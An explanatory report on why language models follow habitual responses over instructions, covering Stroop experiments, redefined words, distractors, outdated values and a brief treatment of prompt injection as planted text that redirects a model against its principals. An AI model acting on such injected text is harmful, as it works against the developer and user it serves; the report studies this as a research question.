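# Prepotent responses and the failure to follow instructions in long contexts

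## What is a prepotent response, and can a language model have one?

A prepotent response is the one that practice has made strongest, so a person or system gives it unless something holds it back. The term comes from psychology, where the usual example is reading. A literate adult reads a printed word before deciding whether to. Language models make errors that look similar. A model told to name the colour of some lettering may instead give the word that the letters spell. Similarly, a model may use an irrelevant number in a sum, report a value that a later line has replaced, or carry out an order that somebody hid in a document it was only supposed to summarise. In each case, the model should ignore some conspicuous content, but the content affects its answer anyway. Researchers have studied these failures mostly in isolation, and it is unclear whether one weakness causes them all or several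 weaknesses produce similar errors.

### The Stroop task

The psychologist John Ridley Stroop published the best-known test of prepotent responses in 1935. A participant sees words in coloured ink and has to name the ink. Suppose the ink is red each time, so that the right answer is always "red":

- On a congruent trial the word is RED. The irrelevant feature, the word, agrees with the right answer.
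- On an incongruent trial the word is GREEN, which contradicts it.
- On a neutral trial the word is SHIP, or there is only a row of Xs, and neither has any bearing on the answer.

People take about 550 to 650 milliseconds to name a patch of colour and about 350 to 450 to read a colour word, according to the experiments that *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) set out to explain. Naming the ink colour of a word typically takes around 100 milliseconds longer when the word names a different colour, and 20 to 50 milliseconds less when it names the same one. When the task is to read the word, the ink colour makes almost no difference.

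Interference is the loss in performance that competing content causes, measured against a matched condition without that content. It mostly slows people down, since healthy adults seldom name the wrong colour. In language models, researchers measure the drop in accuracy or in the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Subtracting congruent from incongruent trials combines the harm from a contradicting word with the help from an agreeing one, so neutral trials are a better baseline. Friedman and Miyake (2004), in *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, used neutral words instead of asterisks to cancel out the slowing that any word would cause. They also distinguish interference, which is an effect, from inhibition, which is a supposed mechanism, so a system can show a lot of interference without having an inhibition mechanism that has failed.

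### Why reading wins

Reading is faster than colour naming, but speed alone does not explain why the word interferes with naming the colour. If the word interfered only because it reached the point of decision first, showing the colour well before the word should make the colour interfere with reading instead. In an experiment that Cohen and colleagues cite, the colour did not interfere with reading even when it appeared 400 milliseconds before the word.

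Their own explanation is the strength of the competing pathways, and they built a small artificial neural network to show how it would work. The network has one pathway for ink colour and another for words. Each runs from input units through a layer of intermediate units, and both end at the same output units, one for saying "red" and one for saying "green". They trained the network on words about ten times as often as on colours, because people get far more practice at reading than at naming colours. Training strengthens the connections that lead to a correct answer, so the word pathway became stronger. The training set contained no trials in which word and colour conflicted.

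The instruction enters through two further units, called task demand units, one for "name the colour" and one for "read the word". They make one pathway more responsive but carry no information about the answer. An intermediate unit at rest has a bias of −4, which puts it on the flat bottom of an S-shaped response curve, where input has little effect. The colour-naming instruction adds 4 to the colour pathway and nothing to the word pathway. When red ink appears, the colour unit receives an input of 2.20 and its activation rises to about 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. The word's unit receives a larger input, 2.63, but its bias of −4 reduces this to −1.37, giving an activation of 0.20. This slows the answer but is too weak to determine it. When the task is to read the word, the ignored colour's unit reaches only 0.14 and passes this on through weaker connections, which is why the interference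 is one-way.

Two consequences of this account are relevant to language models. First, prepotency is relative. Cohen and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which people learned to call four arbitrary shapes by colour names. After a day of practice, the ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes did not interfere with naming the ink colour. After 20 days and some 2,500 trials per shape, this pattern had largely reversed, although nobody had become worse at naming colours. Second, the weaker response depends on continuing support from the instruction. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the activation of the task demand unit, colour naming suffered more than reading did, and it needed more support against a strong competitor than against a weak one. *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) gives an everyday example. A visitor to England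 has to look right before crossing the road, despite a lifelong habit of looking left. The visitor may manage this for a few streets while keeping in mind that they are in England, then forget and look left again.

The model predicts too little mutual interference between pathways of similar strength, and it wrongly predicts that a word shown well before the colour will go on interfering. There are also explanations other than pathway strength. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2025) attributes interference to a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In its simulation, letting the word contribute more made responses faster overall but produced more errors on conflicting trials. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained two linked networks, one of them under pressure to stay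 simple. On the Stroop task, the simple network learned to follow the word and ignore both the instruction and the colour, while the other network overrode it when necessary. In all three accounts, the habit is useful on average but causes errors in unusual cases.

### What carries over to a language model

According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, researchers have applied the Cohen model, with the labels changed, to a remarkably wide range of phenomena. It might also apply to language models, which learn by adjusting connection strengths too. The main phase of training uses vast amounts of text and adjusts these strengths to make the actual next word more probable, so common continuations gain strength at the expense of rare ones. Text very often repeats or continues a word that is already on the page, and rarely names the colour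 of its ink.

Some evidence of such an imbalance comes from models that process images. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined CLIP, a 2021 system that turns pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. Adding a word to a patch of colour moved the lists for different pictures much further apart than adding colour to a grey word did. The word's larger effect resembles the stronger pathway in the Cohen model, though CLIP is old and generates no text, and the size of the effect does not directly measure practice. Language models' behaviour is also consistent with an imbalance. *CogBattery* (2026) reports that they answered with the word on 37.6 per cent of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2 per cent for people.

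The analogy is weakest in how the instruction is handled. Cohen and colleagues set the strength of the task demand units by hand and assumed that some other part of the mind had already interpreted the instruction. A language model receives the instruction as text and has to process it with the same machinery it uses for the content the instruction is supposed to govern. Training has to create whatever serves the function of the task demand units.

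Software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. The context is all the text or images the model has available for one response, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. It usually opens with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the task. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a Stroop experiment on models that accept images, in which the system prompt included the lines "Do not read what the words say. Only report the actual ink colors."

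Role tags are special tokens placed between the parts of the context to mark whether each part came from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool such as a search engine. Many developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks retrieved or tool-supplied text when instructions conflict. In the standard design, a role tag is a token like any other and has authority only because of training.

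Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work out the answer before giving it. The trace becomes part of the context as the model writes it, so the model can repeat the instruction, or the content it should ignore, close to the answer.

### Attention, in two senses

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation goes by the name of attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at one position, it compares that token's query q with the key k of every position up to and including its own, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values v:

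weight of position i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ (weight of position i) × vᵢ

The product q·k is a score for how well a query and a key match. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The exponential makes every score positive and exaggerates the differences between them, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights add up to one. The function that converts scores into weights this way is called softmax.

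The weights are shares of a fixed total, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. If a relevant token has a scaled score of 4 and ten irrelevant tokens score 0, the relevant token gets 85 per cent of the weight. Adding one competitor that also scores 4 cuts that share to 46 per cent. Without the competitor, but with a thousand irrelevant tokens instead of ten, the share is 5 per cent. A strong competitor or a long context can therefore, in principle, reduce the weight on an instruction. This may not happen in practice, because a transformer runs many of these operations in parallel in each of many layers, and training can push the scores of important tokens far above 4.

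Attention in a transformer differs from attention in the psychologist's sense. For Cohen and colleagues, attention is the support that a task gives to one pathway over another. A transformer's attention weights measure only how much information moves from one position to another, and that information can serve any purpose. A model may need to give a word a lot of weight to establish that the answer should leave it out. Patel, Wang and Fan argue in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026), whose abstract Neuroscience News reprints, that transformers lack an explicit architecture for the executive control of attention, and they present poor Stroop results as a consequence. The lack of such a component in the design doesn't rule out that training could produce something that does the same job.

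### Four sources of pull

Content that a model should ignore can distort its answer for different reasons. Friedman and Miyake distinguish three kinds of interference in people, and each has a counterpart in language models. Language models are also subject to a fourth kind, because the material they process can contain text phrased as a command.

| Source of pull | Example | Right answer | Answer the pull favours |
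|---|---|---|---|
| A trained habit | Name the ink: the word GREEN in red | Red | Green |
| Irrelevant text | Ana buys 4 pens at 2 euros each. Her brother is 9. What does she pay? | 8 euros | A sum that uses the 9 |
| An outdated value | The door code is 4417. (Later:) The door code is now 9020. What is the code? | 9020 | 4417 |
| Text that looks like an instruction | Summarise this article, which contains the note "translate this paragraph into French" | A summary | A French translation |

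A distractor is content that is irrelevant to the task and gives no instruction, such as the brother's age. An outdated value, unlike a distractor, was once correct. When earlier values of an item disrupt memory for the current one, psychologists call this proactive interference. Instruction-like text can be a stray instruction or a prompt injection. A stray instruction is there by accident, such as an editor's note left in a finished document. A prompt injection is text that somebody plants in material a model will process, to make the model act on it against the wishes of its principals, the developer and user it is working for.

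The categories overlap. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may obey a hidden order because following orders has become a prepotent response. A similar argument could apply to the sum, since every number matters in most school problems. If that is right, trained habit causes the failures in several rows of the table, and it is probably the most plausible candidate for a single underlying weakness. But a model could also fail because it can't tell which text has authority or can't find the latest of several similar entries, and neither problem involves holding back a habit.

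### How to tell one weakness from several

Four kinds of evidence can separate the possibilities.

One test is whether scores on these tasks correlate across models. If a single weakness causes all these failures, models that do badly on Stroop trials should also do badly with distractors, outdated values and injected orders. Larger and newer models do better on nearly everything, so the correlation has to remain after controlling for general capability, which is what a model's scores on most benchmarks have in common. A weak correlation wouldn't rule out a shared weakness either. Friedman and Miyake point out that interference scores are differences between two measurements and so carry the errors of both, and that every task also requires skills of its own. Either problem can hide a real connection. In their study of 220 students, which used statistics designed to separate out the task-specific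 skills, resisting habit and resisting distraction were closely related, but neither was related to resisting proactive interference.

Another test of a common cause is whether the failures change in the same way when conditions change, such as with a larger model, a longer context, a reasoning trace before the answer, or a warning about the misleading content. If reasoning removed Stroop errors but prompt injections succeeded as often as before, a common cause would be harder to defend. Similar changes would be weaker evidence for a common cause than different changes would be against one, because unrelated failures can all become rarer as models improve.

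Researchers can also check whether the same components inside a model are involved in each failure. The informative experiment is to switch off or amplify a component that matters for one failure and see whether the others change. The component must be reasonably specific, because damaging a part that the model needs for reading any instruction would disturb every task on the list.

The last question is whether a remedy for one failure helps with the others. If the failures share a single weakness, a model that has learned from examples to disregard injected orders should also become better at disregarding the brother's age. This question matters most in practice, because developers would then need only one remedy instead of several. The same caution about specificity applies, because extra training may simply make a model better at following instructions in general. A remedy can also appear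 to work by making the model ignore text that it should have used.

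## Why do models read the word when told to name the ink?

The Stroop task is about the simplest setting in which a trained habit can override an instruction. Both possible answers are visible, and the rule for choosing between them fits in one sentence. A model that gives the word instead of the ink colour may have failed to suppress the habit, or it may have failed at something more ordinary, such as matching forty colours to forty places on a page. Experiments so far partly distinguish these explanations.

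### Lists of up to forty words

Patel, Wang and Fan ran the most widely reported experiment, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of one to forty items, and asked the models either to read the words or to name their colours. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes five kinds of list: congruent words, incongruent words, a mixture of the two, neutral office-related words, and strings of the letter X.

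The models read words almost perfectly. Their colour naming stayed accurate on short incongruent lists but fell steeply on longer ones. People stay about 95 per cent accurate in sessions of up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

| Accuracy at naming the colour of incongruent words | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
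| GPT-4o, all words incongruent | 91% | 57% | 22% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all words incongruent | – | – | 76% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, mixed lists (probable) | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mixed lists (probable) | – | – | – | 10% |

The figures for all-incongruent lists come from TechRadar, and the rest come from Dolan. Dolan presents the 1 and 10 per cent as results for incongruent lists, which would contradict the other coverage, but they almost certainly belong to the mixed lists. The PNAS Nexus press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives a figure of 15 per cent for GPT-4o on forty incongruent words and reports the drop to "near 0%" for the mismatched items in mixed lists. heise's *Stroop effect* also reports accuracy reaching 0 per cent when a list of forty mixes congruent and incongruent words.

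The difference matters because a score near zero is worse than guessing. With six or seven colours to choose from, a model naming colours at random would be right about 15 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's result on the all-incongruent lists could therefore reflect a lot of guessing, and Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) described performance falling "toward chance levels" in an early abstract in *Supplementary Materials*. A score of 1 per cent, however, needs a systematic cause. The obvious one is that the model had switched to reading the words, which is also how Dolan describes the failures.

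One possible reason mixed lists are worse is that the model's earlier answers are part of its context. In an all-incongruent list, every correct answer differs from the word beside it, so each one is another example of following the rule. The answers to congruent items in a mixed list fit "read the word" just as well as "name the colour".

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* offers some support for this on a much smaller scale. Each image contained only two coloured words, and the study measured the probability that a model gave to the correct colour for the second. In 12 of 13 openly available models, this probability was higher for an incongruent second word when the first was also incongruent than when the first was congruent. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call conflict adaptation. The paper also gives a simpler possible interpretation, that a conflicting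 first word makes it clearer what the task is.

The effect of length needs an explanation too. If the model read the word instead of naming the ink on a fixed share of items, accuracy would stay at 91 per cent however long the list was. Perhaps the instruction has less influence as the answers accumulate, or an early slip into reading sets a pattern that the model continues. The model may also process a long list poorly from the start. Measuring accuracy at each position, rather than averaging over the whole list, could separate these possibilities. If the first five answers in a list of forty were as accurate as those in a list of five, the drop in accuracy would have to begin while the model was writing its answers.

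A model can make the error even when it recognises the test. On 10 January 2025, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten incongruent words without any instructions. According to PNAS Nexus, the model identified the Stroop task and listed each word's colour, but got only seven of the ten right. This was a single conversation, so it is an example of the error and does not show how often it occurs.

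### What the coloured Xs rule out

Patel told Dolan that accuracy on the strings of X was "nearly perfect", and heise reports that this was the only condition in which the models were completely correct. Each string had as many letters as the colour word it replaced, so these images were about as crowded as the others. The models could therefore see the colours, name them, and report a long series of them without skipping or swapping items, so a lack of these abilities doesn't explain why they read the word instead of naming the ink.

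Models that can do all this with Xs may not do it equally well with words. In a row of Xs, only position and colour distinguish one string from the next. In a row of words, a model might keep its place by reading, which would make the word most influential just when the model has to name the colour. The model also has to keep each word paired with its colour, and could attach a colour to the wrong word.

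The congruent lists suggest that something like this does happen, though not often. A model that read the words instead of naming the ink would still get every item on these lists right, yet heise reports a drop in accuracy on congruent lists of forty. Those errors must have another source, such as skipping an item or naming the colour of a neighbouring one. The drop is probably small, because the paper's abstract, included in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes congruent accuracy as "excellent".

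The Xs are also an easy baseline. If they were the only condition without errors, the office words must have caused some errors too, even though "desk" does not compete with "red" as an answer. Comparing incongruent words with Xs therefore overstates the harm from the conflict itself. Friedman and Miyake used neutral words to avoid this problem.

Patel takes the contrast with the Xs as a sign that automatic reading in language models, as in people, "requires meaningful words". Results from CLIP, an older system that matches pictures to captions, suggest that, at least in CLIP, text interferes because it matches one of the available answers. Teker and colleagues had CLIP choose among ten captions of the form "The text is written in red color". It chose the right ink for only 20 per cent of incongruent colour words, but for about 78 per cent when the letters were scrambled into non-words, much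 as the Xs helped GPT-4o. They then printed the nonsense word "zarp" in all ten inks and added it to the possible answers, and CLIP chose "zarp" every time. A string of Xs never matches an available answer, whether or not the model reads it automatically.

### More models and other conflicts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, tested 108 models that accept images on 2,220 two-choice trials. Alongside the Stroop task, they used the flanker task, in which the participant must identify the middle letter or number in a row and ignore the others. Accuracy was clearly lower on incongruent trials in every task. The models fell into three groups: some guessed, some did well only when there was no conflict, and some were nearly perfect.

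To challenge that last group, Luo and colleagues used "squared" versions of the tasks, which add a conflict among the answers. In squared Stroop, the model sees a coloured target word and has to pick the option whose meaning matches the target's colour. The options are also colour words in misleading colours, so the model has to ignore the target's meaning and the options' colours. GPT-4o coped with the standard tasks but made errors on the squared ones.

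*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger version of the work, tested 47 models and added more realistic conflicts, such as a photograph of a tennis racket with the label "skateboard". Average accuracy fell from 85.2 per cent on congruent trials to 56.7 per cent on incongruent ones, and from 63.4 to 29.7 per cent in the squared tasks. Guessing between two options gives 50 per cent, so a score of 29.7 means the misleading option was attracting the models.

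On the standard tasks, small models did worse when the features conflicted, while large models did about equally well either way. On the squared versions of the classic tasks, small models guessed throughout, while large models did well on congruent trials and worse than chance on incongruent ones. A model evidently has to be able to do a task before the wrong feature can mislead it, so a small interference score can mean either that the model is good at ignoring that feature or that it can't do the task.

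The flanker results are hard to explain by reading alone. Wang and colleagues found some of their largest drops, 43 to 45 percentage points, in flanker-style conflicts, compared with 20 to 24 points for misleading labels on objects. The middle letter and the letters around it are equally familiar, so training cannot have made one easier to read than the other. The model has to select by position, and it apparently does this badly. A broader habit could still be involved, such as reporting whatever appears most often in the image.

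Models are not always better at reading a word than at naming its colour, either. Wang and colleagues asked about both features of the same images, so they could compare how well each model read the text with how well it named the other feature. For labels on objects, 35 of the 47 models were clearly better at reading, but for coloured words, 37 of 43 did about equally well at both.

Teker and colleagues found a much stronger bias towards the word, perhaps because of the models and the question they used. They combined ten colour words with ten inks to make 90 incongruent images, and asked "What color is the word in this image?" Kosmos-2 never named the ink. InstructBLIP named it in 28.9 per cent of cases, and LLaVA, the only model to favour the ink, in 54.4 per cent. The models mostly date from 2021 to 2024. The question is also ambiguous, as the researchers point out, and somebody who answers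 "blue" to the word BLUE in red may have understood it as asking which colour the word names.

Teker and colleagues gave clearer instructions to Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on incongruent images was 31.1 per cent when the prompt told it to ignore the written word, but 60 per cent with a shorter prompt that did not mention the word. They suggest that naming the word draws attention to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because across nine wordings the share of ink answers ranged from 24 to 97 per cent, and the worst wording, which began "Ink color only", did not mention the written word either. The best asked for "the color of the letters in this picture". Since the model got 97 per cent with that wording, it can see the colour and avoid answering with the written word, so much of its failure with the other wordings must come from how the instruction affects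 it.

Words were also easier than inks to change inside CLIP. Teker and colleagues edited the list of numbers that CLIP uses to represent each picture. Edits that replaced one word with another always made the picture fit the new caption better than the old one, but edits that replaced one ink with another did so in 36.7 per cent of cases. The changes for words were about twice as large as those for inks, and the changes for different inks were hard to tell apart. The method may miss colour information that CLIP spreads more widely over the list. The language models that *CogBattery* tested also read the word instead of naming the ink when the task came as text, so the error does not depend on a picture.

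### Do transformers lack executive control?

Patel and colleagues argue from the long-list results that transformers in general lack executive control, which in people enforces a goal from the start and actively inhibits the habitual response. They say a transformer can only give the word less weight, which Patel calls a "soft constraint" in the interview with Dolan, and that this becomes less effective as the list grows. The abstract presents the limit as fundamental, and the researchers recommend building executive control into future models.

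Softmax, the function that sets attention weights, never gives any position a weight of exactly zero, so every earlier word keeps some influence. That alone can't be the problem, because the instruction doesn't shut off the word's influence in Cohen and colleagues' network either, and that network is a model of human control. Following the instruction depends on whether the support for the colour is strong enough and lasts.

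If the missing component caused the failure, models should also fail on short lists, but GPT-4o scored 91 per cent on lists of five words without it. In the two-word experiment, two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), made no errors in any condition. An explanation based on architecture must therefore account for why the same architecture works for a few words and fails for forty.

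Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Patel's. They note that earlier computer models of the Stroop task, including the one by Cohen and colleagues, needed a hand-built part to represent the instruction. Current models have no such part, yet the larger ones resolve the standard conflicts, so Wang and colleagues argue that control can emerge from ordinary training as models grow. They support this with a comparison to people, whose accuracy on conflicting trials dips when they have to answer very quickly and recovers when they have more time. Increasing a model's size seems to have a similar effect to giving a person more time. The analogy is suggestive, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in their training data and methods, and even the largest did not fully recover on the squared tasks, whereas people do.

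More direct evidence comes from inside a model. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* describes a group of features in InternVL 3.5 4B, a small open model, that were more active on an incongruent word when the word before it had also been incongruent. Features here are patterns of activity that a separate program picks out from the model's internal signals. Setting this group to zero had these effects on the rate of Stroop errors for the second word:

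- After a congruent word, errors rose from 17.5 to 59.2 per cent.
- After an incongruent word, they rose from 2.5 to 20.8 per cent.
- When the second word was itself congruent, little changed.

Some features in this model helped it name the ink instead of reading the word, although nobody had designed them to do so. It is unclear how specific they are to this task, because they were active in many other situations and had no obvious meaning. Without them, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of naming a colour, which looks more like losing track of the instruction than reading the word. Another source of uncertainty is that the program for finding features had learned from the original language model, whose connections InternVL had since modified.

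These results conflict with the claim in Patel and colleagues' abstract that transformers show "a failure to up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference". The two-word study found behaviour that looks like adaptive control in 12 of 13 models. Both findings could be correct if the adaptation is real but too weak for long lists. The natural next step would be to run both designs on the same models, which nobody appears to have done.

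Patel narrows the disagreement further by conceding that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data. But this, Patel told Dolan, would be "a task-specific kind of gating, achieved through sheer exposure". Gating means letting some information through and blocking the rest. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024) describes this sort of learning in standard transformers, which acquired something like the brain's gating by training on memory tasks. Patel's claim is now about what transformers usually learn in training rather than what they can do. The remaining question is whether control learned on one kind of conflict carries over to another, and Stroop scores alone cannot answer it.

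### Does writing code count as passing?

Some models can avoid the problem by writing code. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can write and run a short program that completes the task without error. Such a program can read the colour values directly from the image file, so the meaning of the word never competes with them.

Patel answers that such a model has avoided the test, which is meant to measure whether a system can suppress word reading. People can cheat too, for example by blurring their vision until the words are illegible, and a psychologist would throw out those results. Patel takes the same view of reasoning before the answer, and told Dolan that both methods were "papering over a deficiency at the signal level".

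For code, this is a fair point about measurement, because a program's perfect score doesn't show how the model handles the conflict without one. It does show that the deficiency need not affect the user, as long as the model reliably chooses to write the program. Patel says that some of the models did not do so consistently.

Grouping reasoning with code seems wrong. A model that writes "item 12: the word is GREEN, the ink is red" has broken the list into small steps and restated the instruction next to each one, but the conflict remains because it still has to get the ink from the image while the word is in view. The closest human parallel is Miller and Cohen's visitor to England. Psychologists count holding a goal in mind as part of executive control, so it would be odd to disqualify a model for doing so in writing. Claude got seven out of ten after writing down each word with its colour,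 which suggests that this doesn't always work.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Patel and colleagues had their first results in January 2025, about seventeen months before publication, and TechRadar reports much criticism on Reddit that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were out of date. The researchers had already run a further check in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a smaller sample, and found only "slight" improvements. That counts against the collapse being limited to two old models. But even this check is more than a year old, and none of the experiments on coloured words described here includes the leading models of late 2026. The evidence supports a claim about models up to the autumn of 2025, but it is too old to establish a permanent limit on transformers.

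## When does a trained habit beat a written instruction?

Tests with coloured words depend on a model's vision as well as its control, and it is hard to measure how strongly a model tends to read any particular word. Text-only tests avoid both problems. Researchers can instruct the model to give one continuation where training favours another, then compare the probabilities it gives to each.

### When "doctor" means "forest"

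*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) gives familiar words temporary new meanings. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must complete "a word related to doctor is" using only the glossary. The right answer, or target, is "forest", and the familiar rival is "hospital". The neutral version replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has weak associations, such as "class", but keeps the same target and rival.

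The score for a prompt x compares the two answers:

S(x) = log P(target | x) − log P(rival | x)

Here P(target | x) is the probability that the model continues the prompt with the target. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and each additional nat makes the target about 2.7 times as probable relative to the rival. A positive score means that the target is ahead. Interference is the amount of this lead that disappears when the familiar word is present:

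interference = mean S over the neutral versions − S for the conflict version

Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, averaged a score of 16.64 over six neutral words and scored 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61 nats.

The interference was large, but it didn't change the answer, so a test that only counted right and wrong answers would have missed it. A score of 8.03 means that "forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", compared with about 17 million times in the neutral versions. "Hospital" would have become more probable than "forest" only if the interference had exceeded 16.64 nats.

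Such a shift can still matter in practice. Models often pick each word at random in proportion to its probability, so a rival word with odds of one in 3,000 will occasionally appear if a long document uses the term often enough, whereas one with odds of one in 17 million almost never will. However, the experiment compares only two candidate words, and Wang notes that it does not show how the interference would appear in free writing.

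One flaw in the design is that a model applying the glossary strictly might prefer "tree", because "forest" is now the word's meaning rather than something related to it. The neutral versions have the same flaw, so subtracting the scores should remove most of its effect.

### The strength of the habit

Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four wordings, on 11 openly available models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions. Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats, so the doctor example is unusually strong.

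To measure the habit, Wang removed the definition and checked how far the rival led the target when the model completed "a word related to doctor is". The last column below shows how much interference increased for each additional nat of this lead.

| Type of redefinition | Example | Familiar rival | Mean interference (nats) | Increase per nat of habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning | small = big | tiny | 1.16 | 0.026 |
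| Unrelated meaning | doctor = forest | hospital | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or a name | jaguar = car | animal | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical sense | thread = process | sewing | 2.54 | 0.185 |

Across all types, interference rose by 0.114 nats for each additional nat of habit strength, after controlling for factors such as word frequency and model size. Habit strength varied by more than 20 nats, enough for a difference of over 2 nats in interference, which is about as large as the average effect in most of the models. This relationship supports Cohen and colleagues' pathway-strength explanation of the Stroop task. However, it is a correlation, and words with strong associations may differ from other words in ways the analysis did not cover.

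For opposites, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. One possible reason is that "big" is closely associated with "small", so the habit may support the target as well as the rival. The prompts also asked for "a synonym of" the word when the new meaning was an opposite, and "a word related to" it otherwise. Wang points out that the effects of the wording and the redefinition therefore can't be separated.

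Overall, larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less interference, but the results for individual models are more complicated:

| Mean interference (nats) | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base (1.5 and 7 billion) | 2.31 | 2.71 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| Gemma 2, base (2 and 9 billion) | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | 2.56 | 1.31 |

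In both families, the larger model showed more interference than the smaller one before instruction tuning and less after it. Larger models may learn stronger associations from text but also benefit more from training to use information in the prompt, though two families are too few to establish this.

### Why weakening the habit is not enough

A model could switch its answer from "hospital" to "forest" by weakening "hospital" or by supporting "forest". Wang investigated the difference with activation patching, which copies parts of a model's internal activity on one prompt into a run on another. If the answer changes, the copied parts carry information that affects it.

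The experiment tested five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using only redefinitions of a word as its opposite, such as "small means big". It replaced activity in the conflict version with activity from the neutral version at up to three positions: the word being defined ("small"), its new meaning ("big"), and the later mention of "small" in the question. The score is the share of the lost lead that this patch restored, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a full return to the neutral score. Patching all three positions restored between 0.92 and 1.06. The best two positions were always the two mentions of the defined word, and patching only those restored between 0.59 and 0.89 at the same point in the network.

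Wang then kept the correct patches for the defined word, but took the activity for its new meaning from a different redefinition. This made the target's lead smaller than it had been without any patch. In Gemma-2-2B, the two patches had these effects on the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

| | Target ("big") | Familiar rival ("tiny") | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three patches from the matching redefinition | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
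| New meaning's patch from a different redefinition | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

The words in the headings are examples, and the figures are averages over 32 redefinitions. The patch that failed lowered the rival more than the patch that worked did, but it lowered the target even more. All five models showed this pattern. Suppressing the familiar answer is therefore not enough if the new one loses its support. The instruction in Cohen and colleagues' network likewise works by supporting the instructed response rather than suppressing the habitual one.

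The mismatched patch is a rather imprecise test, however. If the other redefinition was "hot means cold", the patch put activity for "cold" where the model needed "big", so it is unsurprising that "big" became less likely. Wang suggests a better control would take the activity from a different redefinition with the same new meaning. The patching also used the one type of redefinition in which the strength of the habit did not predict interference, so it can't explain why habit strength did predict interference in the other three types.

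### Asking for something other than the right answer

An instruction can also conflict with the usual aim of a whole task. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models familiar exercises with unfamiliar instructions: choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. The models also did each exercise the normal way, which showed whether they could solve it.

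The failure rate counts only exercises that the model solved under the normal instruction. It is the share of these for which the model gave the same correct answer again when the instruction asked for something else:

failure rate = P(usual answer under the unusual instruction | right answer under the normal instruction)

Each task used three datasets. The table gives the failure rate for one dataset per task, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

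| Failure rate (%) by number of parameters | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a wrong option (reading comprehension) | 96 | 98 | 81 | 25 | 4 |
| Give the opposite sentiment (film reviews) | 94 | 84 | 37 | 50 | 9 |
| Double the answer (MultiArith word problems) | 61 | 22 | 20 | 5 | 18 |

Choosing at random would give a failure rate of 25 per cent with four options and 50 per cent with two sentiments. The smallest models failed much more often because they kept doing the usual task. In these tasks, the conflict determined the answer itself, unlike in the doctor example.

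The low failure rates for sums may overstate how well the models followed the instruction, because any number other than the original answer counts as a success, even if it is not double. On MultiArith, the model with 2 billion parameters solved only about 6 per cent of the 180 problems under the normal instruction, so its failure rate is based on roughly 11 problems. The increase at 27 billion parameters is better supported, because that model solved 97 per cent of the problems under the normal instruction. It repeated the original answer on 18 per cent of those.

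Wording sometimes mattered more than model size. When the 9-billion-parameter model had to reverse the sentiment of financial news, its failure rate averaged 57 per cent across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the best and worst wordings must have been more than 80 points apart. In the coloured-word experiments, small changes in the question also made a large difference to whether a model named the ink colour.

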